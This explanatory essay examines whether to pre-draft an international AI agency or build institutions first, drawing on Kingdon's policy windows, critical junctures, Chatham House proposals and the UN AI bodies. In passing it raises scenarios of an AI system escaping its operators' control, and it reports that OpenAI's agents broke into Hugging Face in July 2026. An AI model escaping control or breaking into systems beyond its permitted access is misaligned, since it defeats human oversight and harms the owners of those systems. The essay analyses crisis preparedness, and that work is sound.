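# Ready-made plans for international institutions and their use in a crisis, from Bretton Woods to AI

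## What a blueprint is, and how a crisis can open the way for one

International institutions are bodies that governments set up by agreement to do jobs no government can do well alone, such as steadying exchange rates or inspecting nuclear plants. Many of the large ones date from the aftermath of a war or some other shock. Some founders had a written design years ahead, while others wrote the rules within days, with the emergency already under way. Historians and political scientists have long asked how much the advance designs mattered. The question is now a practical one for people who want an international agency for artificial intelligence (AI), because they have to decide what to do before governments want one too.

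The International Monetary Fund was planned in advance. The delegates of forty-four countries who agreed on it at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944 worked from a text based on two rival wartime plans, one by John Maynard Keynes for the British Treasury and the other by Harry Dexter White for the US Treasury. The United Nations Emergency Force was instead planned during the Suez crisis. On 4 November 1956, after Israel, Britain and France had attacked Egypt, the UN General Assembly gave Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld forty-eight hours to produce a plan for a force, and the first troops landed in Egypt on 15 November. The Fund still exists and the force left in 1967, when Egypt told it to go, but that is a poor test of planning, since governments wanted a permanent fund and a temporary force. Hammarskjöld could also draw on an existing secretariat, a budget procedure and member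 states willing to lend soldiers.

A blueprint is a design for an institution, covering its tasks, powers, membership, voting and money, written before governments have agreed to create it. A crisis window is a limited period after a shock in which governments will accept changes they refused before. Incremental building means starting with a working body of modest powers and enlarging it later, often when a crisis gives governments a reason to. One example is the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the world's financial regulators. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, describes how the board emerged from the 2007–08 financial crisis as the successor to the Financial Stability Forum.

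### Four degrees of readiness

Plans made in advance vary in how much work has gone into them. Some are only ideas, such as the global "red lines" for AI that more than 300 scientists, policymakers and other experts called for at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. A published design, such as the 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal report on controlling atomic energy, is more developed. It sets out an institution's organs and what each may do in enough detail for critics to find faults, but it binds nobody.

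A draft treaty text consists of articles that a diplomat could propose immediately, but it still reflects the preferences of whoever drafted it. Once governments have negotiated a text, the wording is settled and only a political decision is missing. That decision can take decades. States finished negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and it has not entered into force.

Wilkinson and colleagues use "off-the-shelf" for both drafted and negotiated texts, and their main example falls between the two. The United States led the drafting of an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases. The draft was complete years before governments agreed to it in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. Having it ready saved time, which supports the claim that drafts speed up agreement. But no sudden disaster preceded Kigali,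 so the case offers little evidence about crises.

The blueprint proposed for AI would also be incomplete. States would agree early, in a "zero draft" (a first text from which negotiation starts), on the main obligations, the vocabulary and the machinery for carrying them out, but would settle compliance and enforcement only in general terms. They would leave the hard questions about enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty for a later phase. This makes it easy for a government to take part, but the prepared text would lack the clauses governments fight over most, and somebody would have to settle those during the emergency.

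### How a policy window opens and shuts

The standard account of why a neglected plan can suddenly matter comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who studied health and transport policy in Washington and published the results in 1984 as *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide of the same title, he drew on 247 interviews between 1976 and 1979. Kingdon wanted to know why governments take up some subjects and ignore others. He concluded that three processes, which he called streams, run side by side and mostly independently.

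In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should act on, for example because a statistic has worsened or a disaster has struck. In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government propose, criticise and recombine ideas, often for years and often without any minister paying attention. The ideas that survive tend to be those that look workable and fit the specialists' values. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration, the national mood and pressure from organised interests, and it changes on its own schedule.

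Solutions can therefore exist before the problems they end up solving. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) think they may have to, because attention tends to lurch to the next problem before anybody has had time to work out options from scratch. A ready solution helps only if somebody joins the streams, which Kingdon called coupling. Policy entrepreneurs do this, and *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, describes coupling as impossible without them. In a passage that Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* reproduces, Kingdon describes them lurking close to officials "with their solutions at hand, waiting for problems to float by". In practice the entrepreneur presents an existing proposal as the answer to whatever problem the minister now faces, which may not be the one its author had in mind.

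A policy window is a period when a blueprint can be adopted. A new problem, a new government or a shift in the national mood can open one, so some windows are predictable and others are not. Kingdon compared them to the launch windows of space flights, where a crew that misses one must wait for another. Hudson's *Policy Windows* quotes Brunner, a later scholar, who took the metaphor to mean that agendas depend on chance as well as power.

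Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*, a summary of Kingdon for campaigners, lists several reasons why windows close: the problem seems to have been fixed, people decide that the effort is going nowhere, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single alternative emerges. People who write plans have much control over only the last of these. Even there, more plans may not help, since ministers can be as stuck with five rival designs as with none. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that a window can also close before there is enough evidence for a workable solution. According to Cairney and Zahariadis, many windows for major change open, but most close before anyone uses them.

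Kingdon's model needs care when applied to international institutions, because he was explaining how a subject gets onto the agenda of one government, in Washington. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis still describe the joining of the streams as what brings about agenda-setting, although *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*, an open textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges, notes that people now also treat the model as a theory of policymaking. A new international agency needs several governments to put it on their agendas at roughly the same time, then agree on it, and then ratify the agreement.

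The other caution concerns the model's flexibility, which Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, considers both its attraction and its weakness. Cairney also complains that most scholars apply the model superficially. Almost any reform can be described afterwards as three streams meeting, so the model is good for organising an account of past events but much less good for forecasting whether a particular plan will get its chance.

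### Shocks, junctures and choices that last

Kingdon treated disasters as one of several things that draw attention to a problem. The political scientist Thomas Birkland called them focusing events, sudden calamities that alert citizens and officials to a problem and often lead them to press for a solution. His book *After Disaster* compares the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States, and finds that the results varied widely. Public anger at the visible damage from the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, which ran aground in Alaska in 1989, ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 produced less concrete results, because its effects were hard to see and the two sides in nuclear politics were already entrenched.

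The oil-spill case is encouraging for people who write plans, since legislators had been arguing over the matter for fourteen years before the ship hit the reef. But a shock can mobilise a plan's opponents as well as its supporters, and the opponents may have their own plan. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most such events change which issues dominate a field, and that they can mobilise interest groups, which often try either to widen the issue or to contain it.

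Historical institutionalists, who study how institutions persist and change over long periods, call a time when choices are open a "critical juncture". In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), Capoccia and Kelemen say that such a period must be short relative to the process it starts, so a decade may count for an outcome a century later but not for one a year later. People's decisions must also be much more likely to affect the outcome during the period than before or after it. Capoccia and Kelemen insist that scholars name the institution for which the juncture is critical, because an upheaval that remakes one institution can leave others unchanged.

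Not every sudden change is a critical juncture. Sometimes pressure builds for decades until it passes a threshold, and the result becomes steadily more likely along the way. Capoccia and Kelemen call this a tipping point. The choice of blueprint may make a real difference at a critical juncture, but at a tipping point something similar would probably have come about with another blueprint or with none.

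A juncture matters afterwards because of path dependence, the tendency of an early choice to become harder to change over time. The economist Brian Arthur illustrated this with an island where cars arrive before there is any rule of the road. Each driver gains by keeping to the side that most others use, so a small lead for one side, perhaps due to chance, grows until everyone drives there. Capoccia and Kelemen object to the example, pointing out that in France an official rule put Parisian traffic on the right in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests then spread the habit across much of Europe. Powerful people usually make the initial choice, and it becomes self-reinforcing later.

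Like the side of the road a country drives on, an international body's voting shares, membership and mandate become harder to change every year, because staff, budgets and national laws grow up around them. This can entrench a bad clause adopted in a hurry as firmly as a good one.

*The Causal Logic of Critical Junctures* (Soifer 2010) distinguishes permissive conditions, which loosen the constraints on what people can do, from productive conditions, which determine the outcome while those constraints are loose. A crisis is a permissive condition, while a blueprint is at best a productive one that competes with others, including the relative strength of the governments involved.

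The best-known sentence on how a crisis opens the way for existing ideas comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who was writing about domestic policy. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman (1962) listed fourteen things that government did and in his view should not do, including price supports, tariffs and peacetime conscription. In the preface to the 1982 reissue, he wrote that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that when it comes "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". Advocates of many political persuasions have since borrowed the line.

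The rest of the preface is more modest than the quotation. Milton Friedman credited the change of opinion since the 1960s to experience (inflation, high taxes, the Vietnam War, disappointment with Russia and China) and said that books like his had not produced it. He saw their job as keeping alternatives available. After twenty years, government had dropped only one of his fourteen items, the draft, and he did not regard even that victory as final. His alternatives were also only ideas, the lowest of the four degrees of readiness. Ending conscription requires no voting formula or foreign signatures, so his case has little bearing on whether an agency needs a finished charter.

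### What follows for ready plans, and what does not

If these accounts are right, we should expect a ready-made plan to have very little effect for years and then to matter a great deal for a short time, provided that somebody with access to government takes it up. The design that wins should have effects that last for decades, but most plans may never be used.

It is hardest to learn from this literature how often plans fail, because so much of it starts from existing institutions and works backwards. Suppose a historian collects ten bodies that governments founded after crises and finds that nine had a plan behind them. She would find this whether nine plans in ten had succeeded or only nine in nine hundred, because plans that nobody adopted never enter the collection. To measure what a plan adds, she would have to compare how often crises produced a lasting body with and without a plan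 available. Capoccia and Kelemen make the general point that a juncture can end with the old order restored, and that scholars who leave out such near misses bias their comparisons. For this reason, Capoccia's earlier study of interwar Europe included democracies that survived their crises as well as those that broke down.

The COVID-19 pandemic may be a recent near miss. With more than seven million officially counted deaths, it had the scale and urgency that ought to have forced cooperation, but Wilkinson and colleagues judge that it left little or no durable international machinery for dealing with similar threats. They blame disputes over the origin of the virus, politicised expertise, governments that put national interests first, and a World Health Organization that was already weak and had no enforcement power. The World Health Assembly later adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but they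 consider its most important provisions either missing or non-binding. Someone who gives the agreement more credit would call the case a partial failure. Either way, a very large shock and an existing international body were not enough for full success.

The theories also leave open how finished a plan has to be. Kingdon's entrepreneurs need a solution at hand, but it might be a two-page memo or a ratifiable treaty, and his account gives no reason to think that the treaty does better. A detailed text saves time if it fits the crisis that arrives, but may be useless if it was written for a different one. The four degrees of readiness therefore carry different risks and drawbacks.

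An international AI agency would let governments set common limits on the most dangerous AI systems and check that states and companies keep to them. Proposed AI treaties differ over what else the agency should do, such as responding to accidents or running its own research.

There are three views on how to create an international institution. The draft-first view is that somebody should write a full design now, so that governments can adopt it when a crisis makes that possible. The build-first view is that effort should go into setting up working bodies with limited powers, which can then be expanded in a crisis. The power-first view is that the interests of the strongest states decide the outcome, and that neither drafting nor gradual building changes much.

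## The case for drafting an AI agency now

The case for writing a full design now rests on four claims: governments will not agree to binding rules on AI under present conditions, a shock could make them temporarily willing, negotiators would then have no time to design an institution, and drafting one beforehand takes few resources. Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House make the most developed version of this case and conclude that decision-makers in a crisis "should not negotiate from scratch".

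They propose something narrower than an agency, with treaty texts and emergency protocols prepared in advance. They say a formal international organisation for AI crises may become feasible later, but for now they would rather enlarge the network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models. Someone who wants a charter for a new agency can use most of this reasoning, but still has to explain why existing bodies would be inadequate.

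### Why governments will not agree now

In early 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues saw little that either the United States or China could gain from a binding agreement. The United States could already regulate many of the largest AI companies at home, but its government preferred to shield them from regulation altogether. China could not accept inspections that gave outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training methods. Both governments also hoped that being first to build AI with human-level or greater general abilities would give them an advantage their rivals could not match.

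Other governments were not filling the gap. The EU had turned from safety towards competitiveness, Britain had promised regulation and then concentrated on attracting American investment, and many poorer countries cared most about access to the technology. The UN works by consensus, which tends to reduce a text to what the least willing member will accept.

Governments also know much less than the companies they would have to supervise. In 2023 Britain committed £100 million over two years to its new AI Safety Institute, which Wilkinson and colleagues estimate is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. States disagree about basic facts, including what AI systems can do, so any accusation of cheating would turn into an argument over evidence.

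Some of this may be changing. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has since called for shared standards, including on when development should slow or stop. A shock could also quickly change what the US and Chinese governments want. But neither a shock nor a prepared treaty would supply regulators with engineers or give rival governments a shared account of what had happened. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore also want governments to prepare joint investigations and back-channels between officials, and to fund safety institutes better.

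### What a shock could change

The shocks they have in mind include AI failures that spread through financial markets until trading freezes, autonomous weapons that cross agreed limits, and an AI system that escapes its operators' control. Such an event would leave less time for decisions, weaken the people who normally veto them, and make doing nothing worse than cooperating. They see the most promise in crises that hurt all the major powers about equally. An AI-assisted attack that one major power blamed on another would be much less promising, and it is at least as easy to imagine.

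An opportunity to create an AI agency might also come without a disaster. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* accepts Friedman's claim about crises at "about 90% strength" and doubts only that crises are the sole source of real change. Leicht recalls in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the naval arms race went on for four years after the First World War, despite its cost to the Allied economies. Governments signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, once Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. Leicht takes this as a warning, since the incentives may never line up that way for a preventive agreement on AI. The example is less discouraging for people who write drafts, because a draft is as useful after a slow change of interests as after a sudden one.

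### How much governments can improvise

The case for drafting now depends mostly on the claim that negotiators would not have time to design a decent institution during an emergency. If they could, a draft would add little even if a crisis were certain. Hammarskjöld did design one during the Suez crisis, although it was only a temporary force. The case depends less on a crisis coming, because a draft would be useful as soon as governments were willing to agree, and if no shock ever came, the only loss would be the work of writing it.

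Wilkinson and colleagues base their argument on earlier crises, which tended to speed up existing procedures and rarely created new ones. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on regulating powerful AI, likewise assumes that the capacity to govern takes a long time to build, so a government that waits for the uncertainty to clear may have too little time to build it.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to work out what governments could and could not improvise. They used a method from defence planning, in which planners collect a wide range of scenarios and ask what a government would need to be able to do in each, rather than ranking threats by likelihood. The researchers chose four kinds of threat (loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks) and varied features such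 as whether anyone intended the harm. For each scenario, they asked whether a given capability would apply, whether a competent government could field it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They then scored its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

By the researchers' threshold, all but one of the thirteen capabilities they rated could not be left to improvisation. In some loss-of-control scenarios, twelve of the thirteen had no substitute, so lacking any one of them could defeat the whole response. Governments seemed better able to cope unprepared with biological and cyber attacks, for which they already have institutions. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule the researchers tried for setting priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to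 change the course of a crisis decisively, under which mobilising institutions dropped sharply and containing an AI system already in use ranked first.

This evidence is thin, because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, did the rating itself and says the ranking is tentative. It also rated the ability to act, and a government that cannot improvise a way to shut down a model may still be able to improvise a treaty text. As modest first steps, Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and check which of their contacts with laboratories, suppliers and allied regulators would take part in a response.

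Others have applied the same thinking to individuals. *You (Yes You) Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy* urges people in the field to plan in detail for AI suddenly becoming the most important issue in the world, as COVID-19 did in early 2020. It mentions a secondhand claim that such planning helped some people respond when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, which is encouraging, but that event was much smaller. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by gabsherm, adds that researchers need to work out beforehand how they will communicate when an opportunity arises, and finds very little work on that question.

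### An agreement on the shelf

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that for governments to be able to take an agreement off the shelf, states must fix its scope and functions in the zero draft. They could do some of this informally. In the talks that led to the Kigali Amendment, for instance, delegates could explore ideas without committing their governments, and the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance might offer a similar setting.

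Governments should be able to adopt the other parts separately and adjust them. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a menu from which governments would pick the sectors, actors and institutions that fit the crisis, with a procedure for amending the agreement later. After an AI failure in banking, governments might adopt the articles on reporting incidents and leave those on weapons until later.

Governments must also be ready to use enforcement systems that already work, whether or not they add new bodies to them. This complicates the case for a new agency, because an agency that exists only on paper has no inspectors. In the first months, when the danger might be greatest, nobody could enforce an agreement that relied on it. A charter would need to name the existing bodies that would do the work until the agency had staff.

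Existing organisations can also prepare plans to use when a crisis falls within their mandate, without waiting for states to agree on a treaty. The Financial Stability Board already has arrangements for coordinating in a crisis and could extend them to financial shocks caused by AI. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write procedures for cross-border AI incidents.

Wilkinson and colleagues propose bringing governments into the drafting by separating three decisions: agreeing on the substance, formally approving a text, and putting it into effect. A state could then show that it takes crises seriously without yet paying for anything. A TIME article published between Donald Trump's 2024 election and his inauguration similarly called for a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which, according to the article, would not unnecessarily obstruct AI development in the meantime. The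 drawback is that ministers would still have to settle the postponed disputes during the emergency.

Smaller states have another reason to want a draft early. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that countries left out of the negotiations after a crisis have to accept rules that others write, as many poorer countries did after 2008. Middle powers such as Canada, India and Singapore can offer neutral venues, cast swing votes and control some chokepoints in supply chains. They could use this influence better if they had already decided what they wanted.

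### Red lines as triggers

Governments also need to know when to use a prepared agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues propose red lines, limits on AI risk that states would agree on in advance and write into the prepared texts. Crossing one would trigger a fixed procedure. If somebody used AI to help design a biological weapon, for example, states might have to report the threat. Governments could also pass domestic laws under which emergency powers start automatically on defined conditions. These might include powers to demand data quickly or temporarily restrict an AI system, with judicial limits and transparency rules to prevent abuse. Companies would decide beforehand which breaches require shutting down a model or issuing a patch.

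If governments agree on red lines in advance, they don't have to argue during a crisis about whether an event is serious enough to act on. But somebody still has to establish that a red line has been crossed, and governments that cannot agree on basic facts may also disagree about that. Mengesha and colleagues point to climate negotiations, where disagreement over thresholds can block joint action. They also note that AI developers publish very different danger thresholds, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a developer has crossed one. A red line on a visible act, such as releasing a model without a required test, would probably be easier to apply than one on a level of danger.

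The philosopher William MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, uses a trigger for a different purpose. He proposes holding a convention during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. Countries that verifiably paused AI development could send delegates to draft the treaties. The pause would give negotiators the time that Wilkinson and colleagues expect them to lack. If states did pause for long enough, they would have less need of a treaty drafted in advance, but they would first have to agree on the pause and on how to verify it.

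### What a draft costs

The argument from low cost is that drafting is worthwhile when its expected benefit, *p* × *u* × *g*, is greater than its cost, *c*. Here *p* is the chance that a window opens, *u* is the chance that negotiators then use the draft, and *g* is how much better the result is than what they would have written without it. Suppose that a small team costs $5 million, that the chance of a window is one in ten, and that negotiators would use the draft one time in twenty. The draft then breaks even if it improves the result by $1 billion. Wilkinson and colleagues put the worldwide cost of WannaCry, a 2017 attack with software that locked computers and demanded a ransom, at around $8 billion. Preventing an eighth of the damage from one such attack would be a large enough improvement.

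These numbers are invented, but the conclusion survives large changes to them, so supporters of drafting first do not need to show that a crisis is likely. The argument's weak point is that *u* and *c* tend to rise together. A handful of researchers can write a text with little effort, but negotiators can easily ignore it. They are far more likely to use a text whose main obligations their governments have already accepted, but getting that acceptance takes diplomats' time and political will, and Wilkinson and colleagues say political will is what is missing. Postponing approval reduces these demands but does not remove them. The value of *g* could also be negative, since ministers in a hurry might adopt a bad draft because it was available.

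### Prenegotiation

Drafting may be worth the trouble even if it saves no time. Scholars of diplomacy call the stage before formal talks prenegotiation. In *Negotiation and Conflict Management*, Zartman (2008) says it begins when one party considers negotiating and tells the others, and ends when they agree to formal talks or one of them gives up the idea. During this stage, the parties stop looking for separate solutions and start looking for a joint one. Governments can speak more freely about what they want because nobody has made a commitment and they can still leave easily.

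According to Zartman, prenegotiation has seven functions. It clarifies the risks of cooperating and lets each side estimate what it would lose by making concessions or by failing to agree. Each party can find out whether the other would reciprocate a concession. Leaders use the time to build support at home. The parties discard definitions of the problem under which only one side could win, and decide who has to be part of a settlement. They can also set up temporary bridges, such as a ceasefire or a moratorium on weapons tests.

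A draft gives governments a specific text to negotiate over. If a Chinese official struck out an article on access to model weights, the other delegations would know exactly where they disagreed and still have time to look for a form of inspection that did not need the weights. Officials who have argued over a text also know its vocabulary and one another. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend crisis exercises for a similar reason, and compare the result to muscle memory.

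The first text proposed can also shape what follows. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to prevent the building of superintelligent AI, says it wrote *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* partly because members of the US Congress had asked it for concrete proposals. A further version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, says that its drafters are not policymakers and offers its articles as provisions "to have in view".

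Zartman finds that stronger parties usually dominate agenda-setting, while weaker ones do better later, in negotiating the details. In the UN talks on environment and development, poorer countries insisted on procedures that let them comment on the secretariat's proposals. This did not help them much, and Zartman names them as the exception to his finding that weaker parties mostly avoided a bad result.

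Most of these benefits depend on governments doing the drafting. Zartman defines prenegotiation as starting only when a party to the dispute considers negotiating, so a text that researchers write alone is at most material for prenegotiation. MIRI's draft can help a senator see what a treaty might contain, but it can't show whether Beijing would reciprocate a concession.

### Whose priorities go into the text

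An obvious objection is that a draft carries its authors' priorities into the emergency, when nobody has time to question them. Mengesha and colleagues describe how this happened in American disaster planning. In the mid-2000s the US government derived a list of capabilities from fifteen national planning scenarios, twelve of which concerned terrorism. The list was weighted toward terrorism as a result, and the old scenarios went on shaping it long after the threats had changed. British planners made a narrower mistake in preparing for pandemic influenza, which topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020. They did not allow for a virus that people could spread without symptoms.

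Mengesha and colleagues suggest that planners state in advance which dimensions they will use to choose scenarios, so that critics can see what is missing, and that they revise the scenarios at agreed points. Dividing a treaty into separable parts and including an amendment procedure would help in the same way. These steps don't remove the bias because, as Mengesha and colleagues admit, somebody has to choose the dimensions. But an agreement that ministers improvise is also biased, probably toward the few governments in the room, and outsiders may not see it until it is finished. If a draft is published early, other states have years to criticize it. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a single group's draft, but a weaker reason to avoid drafting altogether.

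### Whether planning weakens prevention

Another objection is that planning for a crisis weakens the will to prevent one. Ministers can cite a finished draft as proof that they have acted, and campaigners may come to see a disaster as their opportunity. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that they do not think crises are desirable and that their approach is "explicitly second-best" to an agreement reached beforehand. This answers the suspicion about motives, but governments might still do less to prevent a crisis.

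Zartman argues, more convincingly, that "prenegotiation is crisis avoidance". Governments that negotiate after a crisis do so because they fear the next one. He associates the decision to negotiate with "a plateau and a precipice", meaning a stalemate that hurts both sides and a recent or approaching catastrophe. On this account, governments drafting a treaty together are already trying to prevent the disaster, and officials who have spent a year on treaty articles about losing control of AI may well want them in force sooner.

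But the answer applies only when governments themselves take part and take the danger seriously. It is weakest for the deferred approval that Wilkinson and colleagues offer to attract them, because a government could use the delay as an excuse for inaction for years. A partial safeguard would be a date in the text by which signatories must approve or reopen it.

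## The case for building working institutions first

A government that adopted a ready-made charter in an emergency would still need people who knew how to test an AI model and whose results other governments believed. Supporters of building institutions first think this ability is scarcer than good treaty language and takes much longer to acquire.

Rebecca Finlay sets out this view clearly in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026). She runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies together with academics and campaign groups. Before the UN's first global meeting on AI governance, she asked governments to commit to "strengthening the institutions already doing the evaluation work", meaning the national AI safety institutes. One of her historical examples is the International Civil Aviation Organization, which replaced a patchwork of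 national flying rules. The example supports her less well than she suggests, because governments founded the organization with a full convention in 1944, although a provisional body did the work until enough of them had ratified the convention in 1947.

### What a working body has that a draft lacks

Crises tend to strengthen institutions that already exist. Wilkinson and colleagues, who also argue for drafting plans in advance, found that the 2008 financial crisis mainly strengthened central banks, finance ministries and the G20, the forum of the largest economies. They conclude that "preparation must build capacity before crisis strikes". After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, governments could negotiate through the International Atomic Energy Agency because it already existed. But existing beforehand is not enough, since the World Health Organization gained little from COVID-19. Supporters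 of building first therefore have to aim for institutions with some strength, which is harder than founding them.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 illustrates the value of a skilled staff. The ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and locked files at about a third of Britain's National Health Service trusts. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the technical reputation of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre with letting it coordinate the response. The centre was new, but the government had formed it from existing teams, many of them at the intelligence agency GCHQ. The attack changed little internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or prepared mechanisms. That explanation supports drafting plans in advance as much as it supports building institutions.

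AI testing is a newer field than computer security. The UN's scientific panel on AI, quoted in the Indian Express article *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, called evaluation methods "underdeveloped" and the institutions for independent assessment "embryonic". Trust between governments also takes time to build, and a treaty clause can't create it on the day it is needed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including Jeffrey Ding's study of American efforts to cooperate on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. It found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing its secrets.

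Mistakes made by small bodies also do less damage. Two institutes can give the same model the same test and get different scores because one allowed it more computing time or marked the answers more strictly. If testers discover this in a joint exercise, they write better instructions, whereas discovering it after a treaty has made a certain score the trigger for shutting a model down would cause a dispute between governments. Treaty drafters can anticipate some of these problems, but probably not the ones that appear only when people run the tests.

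Finally, a working body is useful even if no crisis comes, whereas a draft is useful only if somebody adopts it. Britain initially funded its AI institute at £50 million a year. The WannaCry attack cost the National Health Service alone £92 million, so preventing one such loss would pay for nearly two years of the institute. Nobody can count the attacks that testers prevented, so the benefit is hard to prove. The institute also costs far more than paying a few people to write a treaty, and supporters of drafting can fairly say that a government could afford both.

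### What governments had built by late 2026

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted in August 2025, created both of the UN's AI bodies. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, the Assembly appoints them, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They must give governments one summary report a year on existing research. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but cannot tell anyone what to do about it. The panel's remit excludes military AI.

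The Assembly gave the Panel no budget of its own and no right to demand information from governments or companies. The Secretary-General has to provide its staff support within existing resources, and donors may add voluntary contributions if they make them public. The Panel has still worked quickly by UN standards, first meeting in March 2026 and releasing a preliminary report on 1 July. Its first comprehensive assessment is due in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*.

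The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the other body, meets for at most two days a year. The first meeting took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. The written result was a non-binding summary by the two co-chairs. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the points on which the co-chairs saw views converging, including that countries need capacity as well as access and that no government can govern AI alone. Few governments would object to these points. According to an event report by the Global Network Initiative, Ambassador Tammsaar, one of the co-chairs, described the platform itself as the Dialogue's core achievement and hoped that it would produce coalitions to carry the agenda forward.

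Most of the governments' testing capacity is outside the UN, in national institutes. Ten members formed an international network of these institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The network is not based on a treaty, and each institute answers to its own government. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the network released its first guidance on good practice around its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guidance is voluntary and intended for independent evaluators. It covers how to choose a benchmark, keep results comparable, and draw out a model's best performance.

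AISI is the main example supporting the build-first view. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) consider its first three years highly effective. It found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, non-profits around the world adopted its testing tools, and it attracted strong technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. But it has no legal power to make companies hand over models, so it depends on their goodwill.

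Reporting schemes also rely on goodwill. In 2023 the G7 governments agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has since collected and published companies' own accounts of how they follow the code, but it cannot oblige them to take part. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest using this reporting framework to set the minimum that companies should share in a crisis. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023, is also voluntary.

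The newest promises were made in November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), developers promised to report known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models, and a public directory would hold non-sensitive test results. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties. The governments' own text, which the Government of the Netherlands published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), says that earlier efforts had "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation".

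The EU has gone further by placing legal duties on developers through its AI Act. Most major AI companies have accepted a voluntary code on how to meet them. Wilkinson and colleagues still doubt that the system is strong, because it has only €1 billion for enforcement and implementation and because the code is open to geopolitical pressure.

### How a small body is supposed to grow

Supporters of building institutions first expect an institute to start with a narrow technical task that poses little threat to anyone's interests, such as testing models before release. Companies cooperate because the testers find faults that companies would rather fix before customers or criminals notice. Ministers begin to use the results and, after a few years, would find it awkward to make decisions without them. In this account, path dependence favours the institute when something goes badly wrong, because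 ministers turn to the people they already rely on and grant them powers that they would have refused earlier.

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to complete part of the last step early. They would give institutes formal roles in crisis response, place institute staff close to political decision-makers, and strengthen the institutes' contacts in industry. They warn that politicians would also have to deal with rival national agencies and secure lasting funding. Britain may be moving in this direction. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes an October government announcement that included consideration of a law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents.

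The same process could work between countries. An institute that trusted a foreign partner's tests would not need to repeat them, and several that trusted one another could eventually share a laboratory with common staff and rules, which would in effect be an international agency. The UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) is an early example. The two countries' institutes will share information on risks and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, though this is still a long way from accepting each other's results.

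### Where growth can stall

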